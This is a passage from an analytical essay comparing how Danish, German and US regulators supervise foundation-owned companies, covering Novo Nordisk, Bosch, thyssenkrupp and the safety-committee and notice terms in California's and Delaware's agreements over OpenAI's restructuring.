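The authority's more recent decisions deal mostly with directors' honesty and the use of foundations' money. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2017) examined a foundation's grants, loans and payments between 2014 and 2016, including dealings with its founder, and removed directors. In the 2018 loan case, the authority warned that if the money could not be recovered, board members who had helped approve the distribution would be liable for the loss. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2024) dealt with a chairman of Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond who also did other work for the foundation, and criticised the board for keeping inadequate minutes. It ordered the board to keep proper minutes, partly so the foundation could show that directors with conflicts of interest had stayed out of decisions.

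Other decisions concern the board's discretion more directly. Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Påbud om, at bestyrelsen skal sikre balance i uddelinger* (2018) required a board to balance its grants among the different purposes in its charter, and the board accepted the order. The authority enforced a general duty to serve every purpose, even though the board would normally choose the recipients, but it did so only in the foundation's own charitable work. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2021) was more cautious about two foundations whose directors' independence was in question. It let the boards' own assessment stand but warned that conflicts of interest could leave them with too few directors to make decisions.

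| Level | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asset preservation | Ordered boards to demand larger dividends from subsidiaries | Very few cases by 2012 |
| Asset preservation | Ordered a board to balance its grants, 2018 | Board accepted |
| Self-dealing | Reviewed a board's tenfold increase in its own fees | Authority cut the fees |
| Self-dealing | Investigated grants, loans and pay, 2017 | Authority removed directors |
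| Self-dealing | Pursued an unlawful loan and distribution, 2018 | Authority sought repayment |
| Self-dealing | Reviewed a working chairman's conflicts of interest, 2024 | Authority ordered proper minutes |
| Structural | Considered outside investment in subsidiaries | Consent in several cases |
| Structural | Intervened in a family's struggle for control | New charter and a neutral director |
| Structural | Reviewed the independence of two boards, 2021 | Boards' own assessment stood |
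| Mixed | Removed directors for failures that included poor control of subsidiaries | Directors lost their seats |
| Operating | Asked a board about a subsidiary's tax breach, 2018 | Board had to explain |
| Operating | No known action on product safety, plant closures or sourcing | No known refusal either |

The published record is incomplete. The authority removes the foundation's name from many decisions, so they are hard to connect with a controversy at a particular company. It also prefers to use persuasion. Erhvervsfondsudvalget found that a recommendation was usually enough to change a foundation's distributions, and that merely mentioning removal had helped to settle several boardroom disputes. The authority could have raised a company's conduct with a foundation in the same informal way, without publishing a decision.

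Outsiders may not find out what happens to a complaint. A ruling by Erhvervsankenævnet, the business appeals board, describes a dispute over incentive agreements that a foundation's board had approved in 2006 and 2010. In June 2016 the authority told a man who had sent it information that it would use this in its supervision but would not keep him informed. A campaigner who complained about a foundation-owned company's products might get the same reply.

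### Novo Nordisk's new board

In October and November 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board after the two failed to agree on who should sit on it. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair, also chaired Novo Holdings. According to the Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance*, he stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings on November 14 and became chair of Novo Nordisk the same day.

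This was a structural decision, though a new board can then change almost any operating decision. The Foundation made the change as owner, and the Danish Business Authority is not known to have ordered it, objected to it or consented to it.

The Act gave the authority little reason to intervene. Controlling shareholders normally choose directors, so it would be hard to call the change an extraordinary transaction. Section 37 bars a foundation's chair from being an executive of a subsidiary unless the authority makes an exception, but it doesn't bar the chair from also chairing the subsidiary's board. Denmark's code of good practice recommends that at least a third of a foundation's directors, not counting those elected by employees, be independent. The Foundation counts four of its seven as independent, and Sørensen is not one of them. A foundation can depart from the code if it explains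 why.

Sørensen's two posts could still weaken the Foundation's oversight of the company. If doctors reported a serious side effect of one of Novo Nordisk's drugs, the Foundation's directors might have to ask whether the company's board had responded properly, and their own chair would have to answer for that board. Under Section 51, a director may not take part in decisions about certain agreements and lawsuits in which he has a conflicting interest, but the section does not clearly cover a general discussion of how well a subsidiary is run. Novo Holdings has described its relationship with Novo Nordisk as arm's length, which is harder to maintain when the Foundation's chair also leads the company's board.

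### Whether an engaged owner is enough

The Danish argument for leaving business decisions alone is that an engaged owner already watches the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation changed a large drug maker's board within weeks. A public authority would have needed evidence of a legal breach to do the same, and its staff would have known much less about selling drugs. The Foundation also expects to own the company indefinitely, and its directors report discussing how to remain a "stable basis for the operating companies". On this view, the authority should make sure that a foundation has a capable and honest board, and leave the company to that board.

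The authority's practice largely fits this argument. When it removed directors who had lost control of their subsidiaries, it was replacing an inattentive owner. But the same case shows that a foundation's board can be inattentive for some time before anybody intervenes. All three investigations before 2012 began after the authority had tried and failed to get satisfactory answers.

An attentive owner may also want something different from what the public needs. Novo Nordisk's new board shows that a foundation can act decisively when it is dissatisfied with a company's leadership. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation would give up profits to protect people outside the company. The foundation's grants depend on those profits, and unless its charter covers the company's conduct, its directors may believe they have a duty to keep the profits coming in.

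Minority shareholders have a different objection, which is that an engaged foundation controls the company while risking mostly other people's money. Novo Holdings owns only a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's capital, so if the new board made a mistake that reduced the company's value by 100 million kroner, the other shareholders would bear nearly 75 million of the loss. But they could not outvote the Foundation to replace the directors responsible.

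Outside shareholders depend on directors whom the Foundation chose, although those directors owe duties to them as well. The shareholders bought their shares knowing how the votes were divided, so they can't fairly complain about the price they paid. The foundation regulator can't do much for them, since the Act tells the Foundation's board to serve only the Foundation's purpose and interests. They would also be unlikely to support a regulator that wanted a profitable but dangerous drug withdrawn, because they would bear most of the cost.

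## What German supervision covers, and why Bosch falls outside it

Like the Danish Business Authority, a German foundation authority may review only whether a foundation's board acted lawfully. In Germany this limit follows from the constitution, so a state legislature couldn't remove it by statute.

### Legality and expediency

German administrative law distinguishes two kinds of supervision. Under *Rechtsaufsicht* (legality supervision), officials check whether a decision broke the law. Under *Fachaufsicht* (supervision of expediency), they may also replace a lawful decision with one they think is better, as a ministry can do with an office that carries out its policy. Foundation authorities have only the first power. Suppose the car-seat foundation gave all its grants to a well-equipped children's hospital in Hamburg while one in Dresden was short of beds. An official with *Fachaufsicht*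 could redirect the money, but a foundation authority could object only if the charter or a statute ruled out the grants to Hamburg.

In a ruling of September 22, 1972, the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that foundation authorities have only the narrower power. The reason, according to Andrick's *Sachverständige Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Landesregierung vom 01.12.2022*, is that a foundation has fundamental rights of its own, so the state may hold it to the law but may not steer it towards aims that officials prefer. Andrick, a law professor and retired administrative judge, wrote this opinion in March 2023 for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, which was considering a new foundation act.

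The states were rewriting their acts because a federal reform, in force since July 1, 2023, had put all the private law of foundations into Germany's Civil Code. State acts now deal mainly with who supervises foundations and how, according to papers of Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus. Andrick noted in an opinion for the federal parliament that Section 83(2) of the reformed Code makes the founder's original will the standard for both boards and supervisors. If his actual will is unclear, they must follow his presumed will. Winkler, in another opinion for that parliament, described supervision as the state's guarantee that a foundation's boards will keep carrying out the founder's wishes for the property.

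This standard leaves some room for the theory that a regulator should check whether the company's business conduct respects the charitable purpose, because directors who let a company defy its founder's wish for safe products might be acting unlawfully, not just unwisely.

North Rhine-Westphalia's earlier foundation acts had expressly limited the authorities to *Rechtsaufsicht*, supervision of compliance with the law. The new bill dropped the word and referred to Section 83(2) instead. Andrick wanted the word restored, partly because critics quite often accused foundation authorities of practising *Fachaufsicht* and imposing their own ideas. Another expert, whose opinion the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen published, regretted the omission but thought it only terminological. The government had promised in its notes on the bill that the limit would remain, and the legislature passed the act without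 the word.

The accusations suggest that some German authorities may have gone further than the law allows. But Andrick gave no examples, and he didn't connect the complaints to foundation-owned companies.

### What an authority can order

The new act, *Stiftungsgesetz für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (Ministerium des Innern des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2023), makes the state's five district governments the ordinary foundation authorities. A foundation's board must send its district government annual accounts and a report on how it has served its purpose. The authority may also:

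- demand documents, or order an audit at the foundation's expense, if there are signs that the foundation's management broke the law or the charter
- object to a board's decision that contradicts the founder's will or the law, and require the board to reverse it
- order a board to do something that the law requires and the board has neglected
- require the foundation to replace a director who has grossly breached his duties or can't perform them, and suspend him in the meantime
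- remove the director itself if the foundation doesn't comply
- appoint an administrator to carry out its orders if its other powers are not enough
- appoint someone to pursue the foundation's claims for damages against its own directors.

The authority does not annul the board's decisions, but the board may not carry out a decision the authority has objected to. German authorities do use their power to suspend directors. In December 1989, one suspended the chairman of a foundation's board because there were signs of a gross breach of duty, and later ordered the foundation to remove him.

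All these powers apply to the foundation and the people who run it. The act does not let the authority question a subsidiary's managers, give them orders or dismiss them. Unlike Danish law, it does not require a subsidiary to supply information either.

Suppose the car-seat foundation were based in Essen and existed to make car travel safer for children. After press reports about the buckle, the authority could demand the minutes of the foundation's board. If the directors had known about the fault and done nothing, the authority could argue that the founder's will required them to act, and order them to use the foundation's 60% of the votes. If they refused, it could have them replaced or appoint an administrator, who might then cast the votes for the foundation. An appeal against the appointment would not delay it.

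The company's legal form would determine how much those votes could achieve. In a limited company (GmbH), shareholders can instruct the managers, so the foundation might be able to order a recall directly. In a stock corporation (AG), the executive board runs the business on its own responsibility, so the foundation would have to work through the supervisory board, which appoints the executives.

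As in Denmark, the directors' best defence would be that they had put other safety work first. An authority that overruled them would come close to *Fachaufsicht*. The authority would have a much stronger case if the directors had never discussed the buckle, or had rejected a recall only because of its cost.

#### Sales and outside complaints

North Rhine-Westphalia's authorities have little advance control over structural decisions. The state's first foundation act required foundations to get approval for some risky transactions and to report others. By 2005 only a duty to report remained, and the 2023 act dropped that too. Andrick objected that an authority might learn of a bad transaction too late to repair the damage. He cited a foundation that had made a large unsecured loan to its founder, who then died penniless.

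The board still needs the authority's approval for important changes to the charter. But if the charter doesn't require the foundation to keep its company, the board could agree to sell it without telling the authority first. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the Hershey trustees must give the attorney general 60 days' notice before they give up control.

Outsiders have few ways to make an authority act. In 2024 Munich's administrative court rejected a challenge by a founder's heir to the recognition of a family foundation (*VG München's Erfolgloser Dritteilantrag gegen Anerkennung einer Familienstiftung (2024)*). The court applied the older version of the Civil Code and treated foundation law as protecting the founder. Supervision generally affects outsiders only indirectly. A parent whose child was hurt by a faulty seat could write to the authority, but on this reasoning would probably have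 no right to make it intervene.

Some legal scholars have argued that outsiders should be able to sue on a foundation's behalf in an emergency. Andrick reported that neither the federal parliament's legal committee nor the courts had taken up the idea, but feared that the new reference to the founder's will might revive it. Such a right would help if an authority neglected its duties, but it would also let campaigners recast a dispute about a company's policy as one about what its founder would have wanted.

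### Why the Robert Bosch Stiftung has no foundation supervisor

*Stiftung* means foundation, but the Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a limited company (GmbH). The Civil Code's supervision rules apply to foundations that are legal persons in their own right, and North Rhine-Westphalia's act covers only these. The same difference in legal form exists in Baden-Württemberg, Bosch's home state. A charitable limited company comes under company and tax law, so no state foundation authority supervises it.

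One reason to treat the two forms differently is that a limited company, unlike a foundation, has shareholders who can replace its managers. But this safeguard is weaker in a charitable company, because shareholders who can't take the profits have less reason to watch the managers.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung also lacks the means to control the business. The charity holds 94% of the capital, according to Bosch's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2024*. A Bosch family company and Bosch itself hold the rest. Most of the votes belong to a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which acts as the owner in business matters. Bosch says the charity has no influence over the group's strategy.

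This separation was deliberate. The charity transferred the votes attached to its shares to the partnership but kept the shares and the right to dividends. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* cites Hans Merkle's 1972 explanation that the charity could then serve the public without casting doubt on how the company did business. The United States Congress, by contrast, had recently separated large foundations from their companies by making them sell shares.

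If Baden-Württemberg did supervise the charity, an official who disliked something Bosch made could do little about it, because the charity's directors have no votes to misuse or neglect. The official might ask whether the charity should have given up its votes, but that question is about the ownership structure, and Bosch says the arrangement protects its founder's legacy.

The tax office does review the charity. Robert Bosch Stiftung lists an early 2023 notice from the Stuttgart tax office that exempted the charity from corporation tax for 2021. To qualify, a charity must itself pursue charitable purposes and use its money for them. If the tax office found that it had not, the office could make the charity pay tax. The office would have no reason to examine the products of a company that the charity does not run.

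#### The diesel case

Bosch made engine control units for Volkswagen and other carmakers, and some contained software that made diesel cars pollute more on the road than in official tests. Supplying this software was an operating decision, and it affected the health of people who had never bought anything from Bosch.

In May 2019, Stuttgart's public prosecutors fined Robert Bosch GmbH €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff. They used the Act on Regulatory Offences, which applies to companies regardless of who owns them. Of the fine, €2 million was a penalty and €88 million was meant to take away what Bosch had gained. Earlier that year, Bosch had settled with many US state attorneys general, who had relied on consumer and environmental law, not their powers over charities.

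The charity held 94% of Bosch's capital, so its notional share of the German fine was about €85 million, although it had no say in how Bosch supervised its engineers. A regulator who cared only about preserving a foundation's assets would have had good reason to ask how such a loss could happen.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung owns Klinik Schillerhöhe, a clinic that has specialised in lung disease, and diesel exhaust harms the lungs. Someone who wanted to enforce the charity's purpose could also argue that it seems odd for the charity to use dividends from a company whose products helped to pollute the air to treat lung patients. But no foundation authority could put this argument to the charity, and the charity had no votes in the company to act on it.

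The prosecutors could fine Bosch directly by proving a breach of a duty that binds every German company, without having to argue about charitable purpose. But they acted years after Bosch had delivered the units. A foundation with votes and a suitable purpose could, in principle, have stopped Bosch from supplying them if its directors had known what the software did.

### The Krupp Foundation and thyssenkrupp

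Unlike Bosch's charity, which holds most of Bosch's capital, the Krupp Foundation has a foundation supervisor, but its stake is much smaller. It was founded by Alfried Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, the last sole owner of the Krupp steel company, and says it now holds 20.93% of thyssenkrupp. That makes it the largest shareholder but does not give it enough votes to choose the board on its own, so thyssenkrupp is not strictly a foundation-owned company. According to thyssenkrupp, the foundation names two of the 20 supervisory board members under the company's articles.

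| | Robert Bosch Stiftung | Krupp Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Limited company | Foundation under the Civil Code |
| Share of the company's capital | 94% of Bosch | 20.93% of thyssenkrupp |
| Influence over the company | None, because a partnership holds the votes | Largest shareholder, with two seats on the supervisory board |
| Foundation authority | None | Düsseldorf district government |

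An entry in Bezirksregierung Düsseldorf's *Amtsblatt für den Regierungsbezirk Düsseldorf* (2021) shows that the Düsseldorf district government recognises foundations based in Essen, where the Krupp Foundation has its seat.

#### Unity of the company

In July 2018, thyssenkrupp's chief executive and its chairman resigned, citing a lack of support from major shareholders. The investment firms Cevian and Elliott were pressing for a deeper restructuring. Ursula Gather, the head of the Krupp Foundation, denied responsibility for the crisis. She said a break-up would not happen "under my watch" and spoke of securing jobs, according to *Krupp foundation rejects break-up of Thyssenkrupp*.

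That month the foundation also said it was bound by its founder's will to preserve the company's unity as far as possible (Krupp-Stiftung's *Klare Aussage für Stabilität und langfristiges Unternehmenswohl von thyssenkrupp* (2018)). Three months later Gather supported a plan to split thyssenkrupp into two companies, saying the proposal had "overwhelming industrial logic" (dpa's *Key foundation says it supports Thyssenkrupp break-up plans* (2018)).

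An authority charged with upholding the founder's will might have asked how the foundation could reconcile these positions. Outsiders could not easily judge the matter, because the foundation did not publish its charter until June 2021, as part of a research project. Handelsblatt (2021) reported that the charter mentions unity only in its non-binding preamble and that the foundation's legal purpose is wholly philanthropic. Volker Troche, a member of its executive board, said the charter did not require the foundation to keep its thyssenkrupp shares either.

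Gather also argued that by unity the founder had meant undivided ownership. For generations, the Krupps had tried to leave the company to a single heir to keep its ownership from being split. On this reading, Alfried Krupp achieved the unity he wanted by passing everything to one foundation, and thyssenkrupp could later divide its business without defying him.

This is a plausible defence, but the preamble might still matter. North Rhine-Westphalia's act lets an authority object to decisions that contradict the founder's will, and a preamble is evidence of that will even if it creates no separate duty. An official who read "unity" as meaning a single company could have objected on that ground in 2018. But the words "as far as possible" give the board wide discretion, and thyssenkrupp, not the foundation, was proposing the split. There is no known public sign that the Düsseldorf authority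 raised the objection.

#### Jobs and dividends

More recently, workers have objected to the foundation's conduct. In June 2024 a dispute between thyssenkrupp's management and the union IG Metall spread to the foundation, according to Kallanish's *Krupp foundation clashes with union over thyssenkrupp*. The union had complained that management was pushing decisions through without the agreement of the supervisory board's worker representatives.

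The Krupp Foundation has since supported further changes. In its *Statement by the Foundation on the Decisions of the Supervisory Board*, it welcomed the separation of the company's naval business and a longer contract for the chief executive. In October 2026, Gather said she could also imagine the steel division becoming independent (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, *Günstiges Zeitfenster*, 2026). The remark came from an interview by Meinke and Tyrock, *Krupp-Stiftungschefin Ursula Gather* (2026), which also covered her expectations for dividends. She insisted that the foundation was by no means "greedy".

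The foundation does depend on those dividends. It received none in 2020 or 2021, and Gather told Handelsblatt that without new income it could keep up its existing grants for only about two more years. Its purposes are science, education, health, sport and culture, and do not include protecting steelworkers' jobs, so the union could not easily show that the foundation was breaking its charter by supporting cuts. A legality supervisor would have more reason to ask how the foundation would continue to fund its grants, a concern that would favour dividends over jobs if the two conflicted.

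The authority could also have asked whether it was prudent for the foundation to rely so heavily on one troubled company. Pennsylvania's attorney general had raised a similar question with the Hershey trustees in 2001. But Gather wanted to keep the shares, and a German authority would probably have had to accept her decision unless it endangered the foundation's property or purpose so plainly that it was unlawful.

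The Krupp charter is a poor test of whether a German authority would enforce an operating rule, because it did not contain one. Its words about unity, even if binding, would have governed ownership or the structure of the group, not wages, safety or pollution. No German foundation authority is known to have enforced a charter's rule about how a company should treat its workers or customers, or to have refused to do so because it lacked the power.

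### How much the closed files could hide

North Rhine-Westphalia's act exempts the authorities' files on individual foundations from the state's freedom-of-information law. The public directory of foundations lists each foundation's name, seat, purpose and representatives, but not the authorities' objections, orders or correspondence. The Danish authority, by contrast, publishes some of its decisions with the foundation's name removed.

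Parliamentary questions sometimes reveal more. In June 2026 two members of Lower Saxony's parliament asked about the supervision of a foundation with agricultural estates. An earlier government answer had shown that the supervisory authority had known of matters there since July 2020 (Machulla and Kämmerling 2026, *Aufsichtshandeln im Zusammenhang mit der Stiftung „Landgüter Schwede und Lage“*). The public could therefore wait years to learn what an authority knew, and might never learn it if no politician asked.

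If an authority had removed Gather or appointed an administrator to vote the Krupp Foundation's shares, journalists who follow thyssenkrupp would almost certainly have noticed. If a foundation challenged an order in court, the case might also become public. The lack of any such report is therefore fairly good evidence that no authority took drastic action over thyssenkrupp. It is only weak evidence that no authority applied informal pressure, such as a letter asking the foundation's board to explain its position on a plant closure.

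Journalists may be able to find out more than other citizens, because the state's press law requires public authorities to give the press information. Andrick urged the legislature to exempt foundation files from this duty too, but the final act exempts them only from requests under the freedom-of-information law. A reporter could still ask the Düsseldorf authority whether it had ever raised thyssenkrupp's conduct with the Krupp Foundation.

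## What California and Delaware secured over OpenAI's safety decisions

The attorneys general of Pennsylvania and Texas had to argue about what a hospital's existing charter required. California and Delaware were in a better position because OpenAI wanted to change its structure, and they could ask for new terms in return. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 are a good test of whether a regulator can write limits on a company's products into a foundation's duties.

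### Why OpenAI had to negotiate

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would then have lost nearly all their power to supervise the business through the nonprofit.

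At first, California's questions were mostly about property. The Markup (2025) reported that on December 6, 2024, a deputy attorney general asked OpenAI what the nonprofit's assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them. He cited articles of incorporation that "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Attorney General Bonta to protect the charitable nature of the assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus.

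In May 2025, after talks with California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. OpenAI still needed the two states' attorneys general not to oppose the revised plan. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investor. Even if a state had sued and eventually lost, a case that lasted into 2026 could have cost OpenAI part of that money.

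The states promised only not to object, which is less formal than the consent a nonprofit needs to sell a hospital in California. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), he had also refused to let Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, sue in the state's name as a relator.

### The letter about children

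In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, met OpenAI's lawyers in the first week of September and wrote to its board on September 5. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* quotes their statement that ensuring AI is deployed safely is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission, and will be required and enforced" by their offices.

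In a statement reproduced in Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*, Bonta argued that OpenAI exists to benefit all of humanity, including children, and that a company has to stop harming people before it can benefit them. Pennsylvania had used the same purpose theory against UPMC, but Bonta and Jennings applied it to a product sold by a commercial subsidiary.

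They also had grounds for complaint outside charity law. On August 25, 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other technology companies that they would have to answer for knowingly harming children with chatbots. They had singled out Meta, which no charity controls. The letter to OpenAI added a duty based on OpenAI's mission, and a more immediate threat. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm's summary, notes that the attorneys general described the restructuring as "subject to review". The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* took this to mean that the plan was at risk unless OpenAI could show that its products were becoming safer.

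It is hard to tell how much the letter changed ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced parental controls on September 2, three days before the letter and shortly after the Raine family sued. Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged by a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He noted that the pending restructuring gave OpenAI a further incentive to act. But the lawsuit and the bad publicity might have produced the same changes, and no court had to decide whether the mission required them.

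### Who decides about safety, and on what grounds

The California Attorney General's memorandum sets out OpenAI's commitments in numbered clauses. Several concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

**Clause 8** says the charter of OpenAI Group PBC must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The same rule covers the committee's decisions. Ordinarily, the directors of a public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against its shareholders' interests.

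Suppose a new model would help doctors diagnose rare diseases but would also help criminals break into hospital computers, and a delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales. The directors could weigh the benefit to patients against the risk of break-ins, but they would have to ignore the shareholders' lost profits. They could still decide in good faith to release the model, because the clause limits which reasons they may consider but does not require caution.

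Directors might also consider money as a means of serving the mission. A director could argue that sales pay for safety research, or that a more valuable company gives the Foundation more to spend on curing diseases. The second argument should probably fail, because the clause excludes the financial interests of stockholders and the Foundation is a stockholder. But the clause does not clearly address the first.

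The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, equivalent to nearly 17% a year over the full period. Not For Private Gain worries that this will bias the committee towards speed. The group also regrets that the mission-only rule does not expressly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

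Clause 9 of the memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The Foundation and the company must include this right in a contract. OpenAI's committee can refuse approval itself, whereas the car-seat foundation could only replace its company's directors. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, so its oversight should include the testing that went wrong in July 2026.

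The limits of the approval right are harder to establish. The right must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring. The committee's other powers come from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain says is not public. OpenAI must send the attorney general the new contract and any important amendments but does not have to publish them.

Under clause 10, the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get. The first chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The memorandum lets the committee's other members sit on both boards.

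Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the applicable risk thresholds would permit a release. OpenAI's managers therefore can't overrule the committee by showing that a model passed the company's own tests.

The committee's power to halt a release is strong, but the clause does not specify when the committee must use it. The committee already had this power, since the clause describes it as authority the committee "has and will continue to have." The next sentence requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of important changes to the committee's authority, which implies that the Foundation may make such changes. If the Foundation tried to remove the power to halt a release, a court would have to reconcile that sentence with the words "will continue to have."

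### Promises about the product

Clause 12 is the clearest operating commitment. Under it, OpenAI (defined to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries) "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The September letter probably influenced the clause.

The clause is also very general. It does not mention any specific measure, not even the age verification Bonta had wanted. OpenAI would plainly be in breach if it abandoned every protection for teenagers, but if it kept its parental controls and they worked badly, a judge would have to decide how much protection was enough. Texas had faced the same difficulty with charity care.

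Clause 4 could restrain OpenAI in a different way, by requiring it to publish the OpenAI Charter, which states the principles it will use to pursue its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter a key concession, according to Not For Private Gain.

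The group nevertheless thinks the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. A state might reply that OpenAI agreed to follow the Charter's principles, not just to publish them. Even then, OpenAI could usually argue that no competitor met the conditions.

*OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but no clause does so. Clause 13 comes closest. It requires the company to lend the Foundation employees and provide access to its models and research, free of charge, when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore get considerable expert help, but only if the Foundation asked for it.

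### What the attorney general learns

**Clause 18** gives California regular access to people at both organisations. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company four times a year, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The Danish Business Authority, by comparison, normally learns about a company through its parent foundation.

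These meetings let officials ask about safety, but the clause does not require anyone from the safety committee to attend. It also does not tie the meetings to model releases. OpenAI could release a model the week after a quarterly meeting, and officials might not discuss it with the company for nearly three months.

Advance notice is available only for other kinds of decision. Under **clause 19**, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

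- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- moving the headquarters of the Foundation or the company out of California.

OpenAI therefore has to give the attorney general three weeks' notice before it moves its head office to another state, but not before it releases a model, even one that can break into computer networks. The first three items are structural decisions like those Pennsylvania's legislature dealt with after the Hershey dispute. The fourth suggests the local favouritism that Brody criticised, since a mission to benefit all of humanity does not depend on which state OpenAI is based in. Several of the memorandum's opening paragraphs are also about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growth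 in California.

Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation, but only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice. For example, he could have a banker value a proposed sale of the company at the Foundation's expense. He would have to find other funding for a computer scientist to test a new model, and no clause gives him access to the model.

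### What California can enforce

Under clause 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes about the memorandum, so California would not first have to prove that its courts have authority over a Delaware nonprofit. The memorandum has no end date, and under clause 27 it can end only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it.

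The memorandum has no schedule of fines and appoints no outside monitor. California could ask the court to order OpenAI to do what it promised, such as keep the safety committee within the Foundation or hold a meeting it had refused. The state would have much more trouble using the memorandum to stop a particular release, because clause 11 gives that decision to the committee and clause 12 doesn't identify any product that would be too dangerous.

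In clause 28 the attorney general reserves all his rights, so he can still use the older law of charities. California also kept its power to enforce laws that bind every business, which it used when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general also states in the clause that he relied on OpenAI's information being accurate. If OpenAI had misled him during the review, he could argue that he was no longer bound by his promise not to object. But a court would be reluctant to unwind the completed restructuring after investors had bought shares.

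The table separates the Foundation's own powers from what California learns and what it can demand under the memorandum.

| Decision | What the Foundation may do | What the attorney general is told | What the memorandum lets him compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Require safeguards or halt the release | No advance notice, but he can ask at meetings | No particular outcome |
| Protecting teenagers | Require measures through its committee | He can ask at meetings | Some measures, with no stated standard |
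| Changing the safety committee's authority | Make changes, within uncertain limits | Advance notice of material changes | Notice, and probably the power to halt releases |
| Selling control or changing the mission | Consent or refuse | 21 days' notice | Full information, but he must go to court to stop it |
| Moving a headquarters out of California | Consent or refuse | 21 days' notice | Full information, and perhaps that it stay |

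### How Delaware's terms differ

California signed a contract with the nonprofit, whereas Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection after securing commitments as a condition. Not For Private Gain compares the two documents paragraph by paragraph and finds Delaware counterparts for the mission-only rule, the approval right, the power to halt releases, the meetings, the 21 days' notice and the paid experts. The mission-only rule is worded almost identically in both.

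The most visible difference between what the two states secured comes from local interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's published list of commitments does not include a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. It doesn't mention teenagers either, although the list is only a summary.

Delaware may matter more if a dispute concerns the directors' duties rather than the wording of a clause. The California memorandum acknowledges that the Foundation's directors owe duties under Delaware law, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. She put safety first among the aims of her review, ahead of the Foundation's control of the company and a fair financial deal. She hired outside lawyers and had the investment bank Moelis do the financial analysis, but her department's announcement mentions no AI safety adviser.

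### Product regulation or a stronger private overseer

On one reading, charity supervision now extends to product safety. The California and Delaware regulators told OpenAI's foundation that its mission required the company to make a safer product, then obtained a written commitment about teenagers and a rule that excludes profit from safety decisions. Jennings described holding OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety", as part of her continuing duty. There is no known earlier case in the United States, Denmark or Germany in which a foundation regulator obtained so much over a commercial company's products.

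Not For Private Gain argues that the agreements would also, in principle, allow the attorneys general to intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They would be enforcing the duties of the Foundation's directors, so they would not need a clause about the model itself.

The other reading is that the states only strengthened a private overseer. They made sure that a committee could say no, but let the committee decide when to do so. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Most of the directors who would have to impose those values also sit on the company's board.

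Other shareholders have some influence over that board. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove up to a third of them in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote together to reach two-thirds without it. This is unlikely to happen often, and the Foundation would choose the replacements, but the possibility could make a director hesitate before putting the mission ahead of a large investor's interests.

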